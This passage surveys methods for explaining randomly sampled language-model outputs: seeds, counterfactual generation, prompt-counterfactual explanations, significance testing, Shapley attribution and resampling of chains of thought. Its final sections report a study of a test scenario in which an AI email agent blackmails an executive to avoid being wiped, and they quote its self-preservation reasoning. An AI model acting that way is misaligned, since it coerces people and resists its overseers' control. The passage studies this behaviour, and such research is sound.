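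Railton's account strengthens the objection further. He holds that a process that only looks random has no true probabilistic laws, so statistical explanations of its outcomes are impossible. If he is right, the seed is the only full explanation of the draw, and the 30 per cent explains nothing. Few philosophers of explanation have wanted to be so strict. Gijsbers (2011) devotes two chapters of *Explanation and determination* to explanations that look indeterministic although the process behind the event is deterministic. Sober assumes that a probability between 0 and 1 can be objective even when the underlying process is deterministic.

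Replaying the seed can help an engineer reproduce a rare failure and study it, or help an auditor check that a recorded answer came from the stated model and prompt. Both uses require the model to compute the same scores again, which rounding differences on a busy server often prevent.

But the number 0.83 is almost useless to the user as an explanation. It has nothing to do with jobs or commutes, and the answer it selects depends on the arbitrary order in which the software lists the answers. If "no" had come first, it would have covered the numbers up to 0.30, and the same 0.83 would have given "yes", with the odds still at 70/30.

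Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, makes a similar point with a model that takes its seed from the clock. Someone runs it on a Tuesday and asks what it would most likely have said to a different prompt. If the clock counts as part of the model, the answer may be quite different from what it would have said on a Wednesday, although a person asking about the prompt doesn't want the answer to depend on the day.

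In Sober's urn example, a deterministic account of 1,000 draws needs a separate physical story for each one. This account contains more detail than the statement that 20 per cent of the balls are green, but it doesn't unify the results. Likewise, a log of 1,000 random numbers would account for each of the chatbot's answers without showing why about 700 of them were "yes". For that, the reader needs the boundary at 0.70, which is the model's probability for "yes". A replay is useful if it also shows this boundary, because the user then learns that "no" was the less likely answer.

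### Running the changed prompt afresh

Instead of asking why the model said "no", the user might ask what it would have said if the prompt had left out the commute. This is a question about a counterfactual, meaning what the system would or might have produced had something been different. The obvious way to answer it is to delete the commute and run the model again. Beckers calls this the simple semantics. If prompt x in fact led to output y, the probability that a different prompt x\* would have led to output y\* is

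P\*(y\* | y, x, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*)

P\* on the left is the probability of what would have happened, and P on the right is the ordinary probability of getting y\* when someone runs x\*. The original prompt and output do not appear on the right, so the model's actual output makes no difference. The user who got "no" and another who got "yes" are both told that, without the commute, the model would have output "no" with a probability of 10 per cent.

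Beckers derives this from the general rule that seeing what a chance mechanism did with one input tells us nothing about what it would have done with another. In a language model, every token depends on all the text before it, including the whole prompt. Changing the prompt therefore changes the input to every draw, so the old draws carry no information about the new ones.

Under this rule, the counterfactual answer for the unchanged prompt is the answer the model gave, so it is certain to be "no". If the user had typed one more comma, the answer would be "no" with a probability of about 30 per cent, assuming that the comma does not change the odds. This is odd, because many people would expect such a trivial change to make no difference to that run.

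The simple semantics works with any chatbot because it requires only the ability to send prompts. Beckers notes that estimating the probabilities from repeated runs is practical for yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and problems with few sensible answers, but not for long free text, which has too many possible outputs to count.

### Keeping the same noise

Two research groups instead hold the luck of the original run fixed and change only the prompt or the model. They are Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Both describe sampling in a way that separates the model's probabilities from the random part. For every token t in the vocabulary, with probability pₜ, the program draws a random noise value uₜ. It then picks

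the token t with the largest log pₜ + uₜ

where log is the natural logarithm. The noise values come from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). This particular distribution has a useful property, the Gumbel-max trick: the procedure picks each token with exactly the probability pₜ. From the outputs alone, nobody could tell it from ordinary sampling.

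Suppose there are two possible tokens, A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4. The noise happens to be 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The totals are

A: log 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.51 + 0.1 = −0.41

B: log 0.4 + 0.9 = −0.92 + 0.9 = −0.02

B has the larger total, so the program picks B, although A was more likely. Suppose the user changes the prompt and the odds become 50/50. Both logarithms are then −0.69, so with the same noise the totals are −0.59 for A and 0.21 for B. The program still picks B, whereas a run with fresh noise would pick B only half the time. If the change instead raises A's probability to 0.7, the totals are −0.26 for A and −0.30 for B, and the answer switches to A.

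This calculation requires the original noise, so Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token to reproduce it. Setting the same seed would not be enough, because they edit a word partway through an answer and let the model continue from there. A generator restarted from the seed at that point would supply the noise for the first token instead of the next one.

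Ravfogel and colleagues start from finished text and work back to the noise that could have produced it. Many noise values could have produced the same text, so the result is a probability. In the example, someone who sees only that the model picked B at 60/40 can infer that B's noise exceeded A's by more than 0.41. All the noise values that meet this condition would also give B at 50/50, and three-quarters of them would give B at 70/30.

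Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B, a small open model, write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island, sees the gold fade away and ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the two stories matched for a while, but then Maeve wished for her lost love, and the story ended with a kiss. Since the noise was the same, the new name must have caused the happy ending in this run. With different noise, the change might have had no effect or the opposite one, so this run doesn't show that captains called Maeve generally get happier endings. To find out whether they do, the researchers would have to compare the endings of many stories.

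Reusing the noise also makes it easier to detect a change in the output distribution. Suppose one prompt gives B 40 per cent of the time and another gives it 50 per cent. With fresh noise for each run, the two prompts give different answers in half of all pairs of runs, mostly by chance. If each pair shares its noise, the answers differ in only 10 per cent of pairs, and the change is always from A to B, so far fewer runs are needed to detect the effect. According to Beckers, later work by Chatzi's group uses this to compare the quality of different models.

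Chatzi and colleagues used shared noise to look for bias in census records that the same model had invented. They changed a fictional person's sex and regenerated everything that came after it in the record. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when they became women, and most women's stayed the same or rose when they became men. The median incomes of the men and women in the original records were identical, so comparing medians would not have revealed this. But the test covered only 114 invented people.

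### Counterfactual stability and its critics

The Gumbel-max method tends to keep the original output, because of a property called counterfactual stability. Another output y′ can replace the original y only if the change of prompt raised the probability of y′ by a larger factor:

P(y′ | x\*) / P(y′ | x) > P(y | x\*) / P(y | x)

When the odds in the example moved from 60/40 to 50/50, B's probability rose to 1.25 times its old value and A's fell to 0.83 times its old value, so A could not replace B. When the odds moved to 70/30, A's probability rose and B's fell, so A could replace B.

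Chatzi and colleagues tested how much text the method preserves. They took answers to 2,000 real user questions, replaced a random token in each and regenerated the rest. With both small models, the text stayed closer to the original when they reused the same noise than when they drew new noise. This was also true with top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens and can break the guarantee of stability.

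Beckers's main objection is that nothing about a language model singles out the Gumbel-max rule. Suppose an original prompt and a changed one each give A and B a probability of one half. One sampler picks A on low random numbers and B on high ones for both prompts. Another does the same for the original prompt but reverses the rule for the changed one. Both produce the right frequencies. But if we replay the same number with the changed prompt, the first sampler always gives the original answer and the second always gives the opposite. We cannot determine from the model's probabilities which counterfactual is true. Ravfogel and colleagues accept that the choice of rule isn't unique, but defend theirs as simple and well established in research on human decisions.

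Beckers rejects the possible answer that we should look at the sampler the software uses, because that would bring in the clock and the day of the week again. Chatzi and colleagues replace the existing sampler with a Gumbel-max one rather than describe it, and they assume that the model remains the same. Beckers argues that if we can swap samplers without changing the model, the sampler's details should not affect what is true of the model. That leaves only the probabilities, and therefore the simple semantics.

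Beckers also shows that the Gumbel-max rule does more than keep outputs stable. In his example, a model gives outputs A, B and C probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and it produces B. Under a changed prompt, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. B is now impossible, and stability allows either A or C. The simple semantics gives A and C probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but the Gumbel-max rule gives them 0.35 and 0.65. He sees no reason why B having come up should justify the shift towards C.

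His alternative is to impose stability directly. We exclude the outputs that stability forbids and share out the probability among the rest in proportion to the model's own figures. This needs no particular sampler, so it works on a closed chatbot. Here are the chances of B under each method, for a run that gave B when the odds were 60/40 in favour of A:

| Odds of A to B after the change | Fresh run | Gumbel-max, noise inferred from the output | Stability imposed directly |
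|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 70/30 | 30% | 75% | 30% |

The direct method also has a flaw. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, hold that counterfactuals for individual runs should average out to what the changed prompt produces. Fresh runs pass this test, and so does Gumbel-max. If the changed prompt gives A and B equal chances, Gumbel-max keeps B in the 40 per cent of runs that gave B and switches one-sixth of the others from A to B, for a total of 50 per cent. The direct method also keeps every B but switches half of the other runs, for a total of 70 per cent. This may not trouble Beckers, who intends the method as a deliberate bias for particular purposes, but the method's results do not describe how often an output would occur.

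Fresh runs and Gumbel-max give all the same frequencies, so no experiment on outputs can show which is right about a single run, and the choice between them has to depend on the purpose. Keeping the noise suits a writer who wants to change a character's name and keep most of the story, or a researcher who wants to compare two prompts or models with fewer runs. Keeping the noise also requires control over the sampler, which the best-known commercial chatbots do not give their users.

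Stability is a drawback when someone wants a counterfactual explanation, which is a small change to the prompt that would have produced a very different output. For example, a user might ask for the smallest change to the job offer that would turn "no" into "yes". A method that tends to preserve the original answer makes such changes harder to find, so Beckers recommends fresh runs or a rule that favours outputs far from the original. Fresh runs are also better for predicting how a prompt will behave in future, because the next user's output will come from a new random draw.

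### When the same token means something else

Pona and colleagues criticise both Gumbel-max papers for carrying over tokens instead of meanings. They imagine a model playing an adventure game by choosing numbered options. It meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. They then ask what it would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Because the model picked "2" when it met the bear, the Gumbel-max method predicts "2" again, so it uses a cautious choice to predict a brave one.

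Their remedy, abstract counterfactuals, works with a description of the action, such as "cautious" for hiding from the bear. The method estimates how likely a cautious or a brave act would be in the jungle, given that the model was cautious in the woods. It then chooses among the jungle options using the model's probabilities, favouring those that fit the description. It needs only samples from the model, but many of them. A person or another language model also has to choose the descriptions.

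To test the method, Pona and colleagues altered the internal workings of GPT-2 XL, an old and fairly small model, so that it wrote biographies more like those of women than those of men. They asked how each of 250 biographies would have read after the alteration. With the token-level method, the most likely profession differed from the original in 40 per cent of cases. With abstract counterfactuals and profession as the chosen description, it differed in 4 per cent. In a similar test on the emotions in online comments, the rate fell from 32 to 2 per cent for the same model.

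These figures show only that the method keeps what it is designed to keep. Ravfogel and colleagues found that the same kind of alteration changed people's professions as well as their gender, and reported this as an unwanted side effect. A method that holds the profession fixed would hide that effect from anyone looking for bias. It suits a user who wants to know how the same nurse's biography would have read if the nurse had been a man, but a user who wants to know whether the model would still make the person a nurse needs a method that lets the profession change.

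## Finding what in the prompt changes the range of outputs

A bank can use a counterfactual to explain why it refused a loan, such as "you would have got the loan if you had asked for $16,000 less." With ordinary decision software, anyone can check this by changing the amount and running the software again. The same application always gets the same decision, so if the decision changes, the new amount is the reason.

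The check fails with a chatbot. The job-offer prompt, for instance, gives "yes" in 70 per cent of runs. A user who gets "no", deletes a polite greeting and then gets "yes" might credit the deletion, but rerunning the original prompt would also have had a 70 per cent chance of giving "yes". The user has to run each prompt many times and compare the two distributions of outputs. Comparing distributions also avoids the dispute over what one particular run would have produced.

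How much the prompt matters, compared with random variation between runs, depends on what the user measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. The version of the prompt accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the ideas' originality, and reruns of the same prompt on the same model for 11 per cent. For the number of ideas, the prompt accounted for 4 per cent and reruns for 34 per cent. If a user ran each prompt once on one model and counted the ideas, the differences would mostly have come from random variation between runs.

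### From single outputs to a score

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, name four obstacles to explaining generative AI in the way the bank explains its loan decisions. One is that generated text is not a decision that can flip, so they add a classifier, a second program that scores each output for one characteristic, such as toxicity. Another is that word order and grammar matter in a prompt, whereas most existing methods treat the input as an unordered set of features. Their method lets the user choose the pieces to test, which can be words, sentences or whole documents. A third is that it is unclear what should replace a removed piece. They mostly use underscores, which show the model that something is missing.

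The last obstacle is randomness, so Goethals and colleagues run each version of the prompt many times, combine the classifier's results into one score, and set a threshold. A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of pieces of the prompt that moves the score across the threshold when the user masks all of them, but not when the user masks only some of them.

In their main example, Goethals and colleagues had GPT-2 write 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" and scored each story's sentiment. Most stories were negative but some were positive, so it would be wrong to say that removing "horrible" turns a negative story into a positive one. In 100 runs without the word, the average score rose from below zero to above it. The explanation is therefore that without "horrible" in the prompt, the average sentiment would be positive. Many of the new stories were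 still negative, and they point out that someone who wanted very negative stories to be rare would get a different explanation, or none.

The choice of score can reverse the result. In a hypothetical example, the stories' sentiment is scored from −1 to +1, and masking one word in the prompt changes the stories differently from masking another.

| Prompt | Stories | Average | Share below −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
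| Original | 70% score −0.8, 30% score +0.6 | −0.38 | 70% |
| Word A masked | 40% score −0.8, 60% score +0.6 | +0.04 | 40% |
| Word B masked | All score −0.1 | −0.10 | 0% |

If the average score has to be above zero, only word A is the explanation, but if at most 5 per cent of stories may score below −0.5, only word B is. A user can't interpret such an explanation without knowing which score and threshold it is based on.

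### The search and its results

In the first phase, the algorithm runs the original prompt, usually ten times, and stops if the score is already below the threshold. Otherwise it masks each word in turn, runs each masked version ten times and records the scores. In the second phase, it counts each word as an explanation if masking it brought the score below the threshold. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. It stops after five explanations or 60 seconds.

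Goethals and colleagues tried this on two small open models, LLaMA 3.1-8B and OLMo 2 1B. In the first case study, the models wrote news articles from real headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. The researchers chose headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, and stress that they could equally have chosen left-leaning ones. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", eight of ten articles from each model leaned right. With LLaMA, masking "RFK" cut the number of right-leaning articles to three. With OLMo, masking "Trump" cut it to none, and masking "to" cut it to one.

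In a headline about the death of a Boeing whistleblower, masking any one of the words "from", "is", "2nd", "to" or "die" reduced the share of OLMo's articles that leaned right from seven in ten to none. These drops are too large to be chance, but the words are unlikely to carry a political slant of their own. Perhaps the blank itself changes what the model writes, because the text no longer looks like a headline. Adding a blank without hiding any word would test this.

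A follow-up with new headlines gives better evidence. The researchers took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations, relative to how often they appeared in headlines, and picked the 100 unused headlines with the most of these words. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8 per cent of the time for these headlines and 38.3 per cent for 100 random ones. When the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the rate fell to 31.4 per cent. Luck in the original ten runs can't explain this, since the headlines were new. But the researchers did not replace other words for comparison, so some of the fall may come from rewording itself.

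The second study looked for rare toxic outputs, so it used 100 runs per version and a threshold of 5 in 100. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from a collection that mixes neutral prompts with ones known to induce toxic text, and most of them never produced any. The worst prompt for LLaMA, a fragment about a "band of merry Trump-", led to toxic text in 27 runs, while OLMo produced it in 3. Another model then wrote new prompts around five words from the explanations, and OLMo's outputs for these were toxic 3.0 per cent of the time. The rate was 2.3 per cent for prompts built from random words in the worst original prompts, and 0.6 per cent for the collection as a whole. With 100 samples in each group, the difference between 3.0 and 2.3 per cent could easily be due to chance.

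In the third study, the models continued long story prompts, and the algorithm masked whole sentences instead of words. Paraphrasing the sentences it identified reduced OLMo's average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing the same number of random sentences reduced it to 0.31. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing anything at all. (The random choice also hit a sentence from the explanation in about a third of cases, which narrows the gap.)

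The algorithm found no explanation for some headlines. Goethals and colleagues note that this can be informative, because when a model leans one way whatever the prompt, no particular words in the prompt cause the lean. However, the algorithm would also return no explanation if its search ran out of time.

### How ten runs produce false explanations

Goethals and colleagues describe their explanations as correct, meaning that the listed words cause the outputs. Ten runs per version are often too few to establish causation. The following example is invented, and the calculation is not theirs.

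Suppose that 60 per cent of a prompt's outputs have the characteristic, and that masking a certain word has no effect. Ten runs of the masked version will contain six such outputs on average, but the number varies. The chance of exactly k in n runs, when the true rate is p, is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The chances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 0.166, so a harmless word falls below a threshold of five about 17 per cent of the time. If the algorithm tests 15 harmless words, the chance that none falls below the threshold is 0.834¹⁵, or about 0.07, which leaves about a 93 per cent chance of at least one false explanation.

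The published results also list words whose masking left exactly five right-leaning articles out of ten. Counting five as a pass makes the problem worse:

| True rate | One harmless word scores below five | Any of 15 scores below five | Any of 15 scores five or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 93% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 5% | 52% | 91% |
| 80% | 0.6% | 9% | 39% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% |

Most of the headlines in the political study scored eight or more, where the danger is smaller. But the researchers selected them for their high scores, and a headline with a true rate of 60 per cent scores eight or more in 17 per cent of sets of ten runs. Some of the true rates are therefore probably lower than the scores. Chance is also less likely to produce a large drop. At a true rate of 60 per cent, a word that has no effect scores zero or one only about twice in a thousand sets. Chance is therefore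 a poor explanation for the score of "Trump" in the RFK headline, but it could easily explain many of the scores of four or five.

Even 100 runs are too few when the true rate is close to the threshold. One toxicity prompt gave toxic text in 6 of 100 runs with OLMo. If its true rate is 6 per cent, masking a word that has no effect on that rate will still give 5 or fewer toxic outputs in 100 runs 44 per cent of the time.

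Small samples also hide real effects. If masking a word cuts an output's true rate from 60 to 40 per cent, that output will still appear in at least five of ten runs 37 per cent of the time.

### Testing whether the distribution moved

Statisticians have a standard way to tell a real effect from luck. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, applied it to changes in prompts, and they published a fuller version as *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025). Their method needs no classifier and works on any chatbot:

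1. Run the original prompt and the changed prompt the same number of times.
2. Score how similar in meaning the outputs of the original prompt are to each other, and how similar they are to the outputs of the changed prompt. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, supplies these scores.
3. Measure how much the two sets of similarity scores differ. This is the effect size, and it is larger when the change of prompt moved the outputs further than reruns do.
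4. Shuffle all the outputs, deal them into two groups at random, and measure the difference again. Repeat this many times.

If the change of prompt had no effect, the real grouping is no different from a random one. With B shuffles, of which c give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

A small p-value means that luck would rarely produce so large a difference. Someone who tests many words needs a stricter cutoff, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by the number of tests. For 15 words, each p-value must be below 0.0033.

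In the main experiment, the researchers put an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" before a medical question and tested whether the answers changed. None of the four medical roles had a significant effect on GPT-4's answers, but "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (someone who assesses papers for an AI conference) did. For Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model, three of the medical roles had a significant effect and none of the other roles did. The researchers conclude that small models are less robust. Across nine models and eight roles, 18 of the 72 tests passed the usual 5 per cent significance cutoff, where chance alone would produce three or four.

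The verdicts also depend on the embedding model. When the researchers switched to three others, all eight roles, including "doctor", had significant effects, but the sizes differed greatly. With one of the three, the effect was 0.48 for "child" and 0.07 for "doctor". The size of a shift is therefore more useful to a user than a verdict of "significant". Automatic similarity scores can miss a contradiction, so it is safer to count the answers when the question is yes-or-no.

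The main cost is the runs. Embeddings are cheap: Rauba and colleagues estimate $2 to $13 for a study with 50,000 changed prompts, at prices from January 2025. The usual formula for comparing two proportions gives a rough idea of how many runs each version of a prompt needs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 60 per cent:

| Rate after masking | Runs per version, one word tested | Runs per version, 15 words tested | Total for 15 words and the original |
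|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 36 | about 580 |
| 40% | 95 | 170 | about 2,700 |
| 50% | 385 | 700 | about 11,200 |

The search with ten runs per version would need 160 runs. To reduce false explanations without adding runs for every version, the search can treat these as a first screening and retest only the words that pass. In the invented case with a true rate of 60 per cent, two or three of the 15 harmless words pass the screening. If each then gets 100 new runs, its count falls below 50 less than 2 per cent of the time. The chance that any false explanation survives both rounds is about 4 per cent, compared with 93 per cent after the first round alone, and the total is roughly 400 runs. The second round has to use new runs because reusing the old ones would count the chance results that let a word pass the screening twice.

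### Giving every word a share

Attribution methods give each part of the prompt a number for its influence, whether or not it moves the output across a threshold. One of the best known uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the chance of "no" to the job offer depends on two details in the prompt:

| Details in the prompt | Chance of "no" |
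|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Good salary only | 10% |
| Long commute only | 50% |
| Both | 30% |

The commute adds 30 points on its own and 20 when the salary is already there, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. The salary takes away 10 points on its own and 20 when the commute is there, so its value is −15. Together they make 10 points, exactly the difference between a prompt with both details and a prompt with neither. For n parts, the value of part i is

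φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v is the quantity to explain, here the chance of "no". These values explain the output distribution, so they are the same for a user who got "no" and a user who got "yes".

In practice, v has to come from runs of the model, which vary. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyses how this variation affects the method's guarantees. The calculation uses the same sets of parts several times, adding their results in some places and subtracting them in others. If the software runs the model again each time, the results no longer cancel. For example, if "long commute only" gives 50 per cent at one point and 60 per cent at another, the two values above become 25 and −20, which add up to 5 points instead of 10.

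Storing each result and reusing it saves time and makes the values add up to the correct total. Naudot and colleagues warn that it may also make the model look less random than it is. A stored result can still come from a single unrepresentative run, in which case a word with no effect gets a value other than zero. Averaging many runs for each set brings the values closer to the true ones but does not by itself make them add up. Storing and reusing those averages would make the values both more accurate and consistent with the total.

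That would take many runs, because n parts form 2ⁿ sets. Ten parts make 1,024 sets, or more than 100,000 runs at 100 runs each. *Shapley in Context* (2026), which applies Shapley values to language models that analyse financial text, also lists the amount of computation as a notable limitation. Naudot and colleagues tested two shortcuts with GPT-4.1 mini, which they asked to name a disease from a list of symptoms. One removed a single symptom at a time, and the other tried only combinations of three neighbouring symptoms. Both were much faster than storing the results for every set, but their approximations were less reliable. In this test, v measured how similar each answer was to the answer the full list had produced in one run. The values therefore showed which symptoms kept the model's answers close to that one answer, which another run might not have given.

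Surrogate methods save runs by trying only some of the combinations and fitting a simple equation to the results. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, presents one called gSMILE. It drops various words from the prompt, runs the model on each altered prompt, and measures how far the new output is from the original one in meaning. It then fits

distance ≈ θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ

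where zᵢ is 1 if the prompt kept word i and 0 if it did not. Altered prompts that stay closer to the original count for more in the fit. The size of θᵢ indicates how strongly word i affects the output, and a heatmap shows the user these weights.

Dehghani defines the distance as a comparison of output distributions, but the procedure for language models compares a single text from each altered prompt with a single text from the original prompt. The measured distance therefore includes ordinary variation between runs, and even rerunning the unchanged prompt would produce some distance. The weights also give the size of a change but not its direction, so a word with a large weight may have changed the verdict or only the phrasing.

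Dehghani tested the fit with three models on the prompt "What is the meaning of life?" The equation explained about 70 per cent of the variance in distances with 32 altered prompts, but only 24 to 43 per cent with 256. Six words allow only 64 combinations, so the larger set must have repeated some prompts. Sampling can produce different outputs from identical prompts, and no weighting of words can account for those differences. This may explain part of the drop, although a small set is also easier to fit by chance.

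In another test, Dehghani added a meaningless symbol to the end of ten prompts and compared the weights before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for LLaMA and Claude. Rerunning the whole procedure ten times on a single prompt gave almost the same weights with GPT-3.5, but the weights varied more with the other two models. A user who sees one heatmap can't tell how much it would change on a rerun. The heatmaps did agree well with labels marking which words ought to matter, but a heatmap can match those labels and still be wrong about what influenced the model.

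### Prompt and seed in images

With image generators, researchers can often separate the effect of the prompt from chance by holding the seed fixed. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) did this for 1,000 prompts, comparing an original image with one that had the same seed but one different style word, and with another that had the same words but a different seed. The new seed changed the image more on every measure, but changing the subject of the picture could have a much larger effect than changing one style word. The seed affects layout, as *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) also found, but seems to matter less for content. In *VisualPrompter* (2025), switching between five seeds barely changed average scores over more than a thousand prompts, though such an average can hide large changes in individual pictures. *Words Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024) found that the variation between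 seeds depended on features of the prompt such as its length and keywords. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) traces one limit on this variation to the first steps of generation, when the model settles on much the same overall structure whatever the seed.

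## What a model's written reasoning explains

Many recent language models are reasoning models, which write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. When a product displays these steps, they look like the explanation a user wants, because they set out considerations, weigh them and reach a conclusion.

But the model samples its reasoning token by token, just as it samples the answer, so it can reason differently in another run of the same prompt. Suppose the user with the job offer consults a reasoning model, and it writes mostly about the commute before concluding "no". In another run, it might write mostly about the salary and conclude "yes". The displayed text doesn't reveal whether the model would have concluded "no" without the remark about the commute. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that researchers therefore can't understand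 a reasoning model from a single chain of thought and have to study the distribution of possible chains.

### Restarting the reasoning partway

Nobody can list every chain of thought a model might write, but researchers can cut one short and see where it leads. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, test a sentence in four steps:

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue to a final answer 100 times.
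2. Cut it just after the sentence and do the same.
3. From the runs that started before the sentence, keep only those whose next sentence has a different meaning. An embedding model measures the similarity.
4. Compare the final answers of the runs that kept the sentence with those of the runs that replaced it.

The importance of a sentence S is then

importance(S) = D[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ]

where T is the replacement, T ≉ S means that the two differ in meaning, A′ is the final answer after a replacement, and A is the final answer after S itself. D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

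D[P ‖ Q] = Σ P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum runs over all the possible answers a, and the result is 0 if the distributions are identical.

Take the remark about the commute. In this invented example, the model answers "no" in 60 per cent of runs that keep the remark. The runs that started just before it turn out as follows:

| Next sentence | Share of runs | "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| About the commute | 80% | 60% |
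| About something else | 20% | 20% |
| All runs | 100% | 52% |

Comparing 20 per cent with 60 per cent gives an importance of 0.2 × log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 × log(0.8/0.4), or 0.33. Without step 3, the comparison would be between 52 and 60 per cent, giving an importance of only 0.01. The remark would look unimportant merely because the model nearly always writes something like it. Both comparisons are useful, since the 8-point gap measures how much it mattered that this run happened to include the remark, and the 40-point gap measures how much the model's answers depend on the idea.

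Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a small open model, DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, or expressed doubt and backtracked, affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations.

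An older test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, gives a different ranking and makes calculations look most important. But a calculation often follows almost inevitably from an earlier plan, so a sentence that changes the plan can matter more. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned toward 20, because its plan led it to multiply five digits by four, the most binary digits each can take. The right answer is 19, since the leading 6 needs only three.

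### Which steps change the answer

Readers can't easily tell which steps in a model's written reasoning are decisive. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. A model's solution to a geometry problem included a step about a possible error in the setup and a later one about whether the error was in the coordinates of point A. The earlier step did not change the chance of reaching the run's final answer, while the later one, which exposed a wrong sign, raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent.

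Du and colleagues restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each step of their solutions to mathematics problems. They measured each step's advantage, which is the chance of reaching the run's final answer after the step minus the chance before it. The 8-point gap in the example above is an advantage in this sense. For the smallest model, fewer than 2 per cent of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Larger language models then read the solutions and tried to pick out these steps. The best did better than guessing, but it scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training models for the task helped much more with solutions that ended in a wrong answer than with correct ones. Only language models were tested as readers, so people might do better or worse.

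Some steps in a model's written reasoning change nothing because the answer is already settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of each answer as the reasoning went on. The probabilities often shifted to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with negligible effect on performance. A reader may mistake the paragraphs after the shift for a careful check.

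A reasoning step can be necessary even if it doesn't change the probability of a correct answer. Du and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. No single step improves its chances, although the answer depends on the steps. When they switched on the smallest model's thinking mode, which makes it reason at length, the share of solutions that were likely to end correctly from the first step onwards rose from 24 to 61 per cent. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. This may be too strong, because a model that reliably works out a sum in writing would also be likely to succeed from the first step, yet might fail if it had to answer at once.

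### When the reasoning states a motive

Resampling can also test whether the reason a model gives for an action influenced it. Macar and colleagues used a scenario in which an AI system called Alex handles email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and is about to wipe and replace Alex. Some models threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

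The researchers took 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four open models and restarted them 100 times from each sentence. A model may drop an idea at one point and bring it back a few sentences later, so they cut the text again wherever the idea returned, and repeated this until it no longer came back. The number of cuts needed is the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated the sentence's importance using only the runs in which the idea never reappeared.

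Sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four cuts. Removing them barely changed what the models did, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. For a model choosing between two actions at even odds, that would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, mattered more.

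A user who read one of these texts would probably conclude that the model threatened Kyle to save itself. The results are evidence against that conclusion but don't refute it. Every restarted run still had the emails about the wipe in its prompt, so the planned wipe could have influenced the model even without a sentence about survival in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and note that the model's internal workings may differ from what it writes.

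### Why handwritten edits mislead

Macar and colleagues compared two ways of testing how a sentence in a model's reasoning affects whether it goes on to blackmail someone. The easier way is to type in a new sentence, such as a doubt about whether blackmail is right. The other is to restart the model at that point and use a sentence of similar meaning that it produces itself. Sentences written by hand, or taken from other models or other runs of the same model, had little effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model produced at that point had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail entirely.

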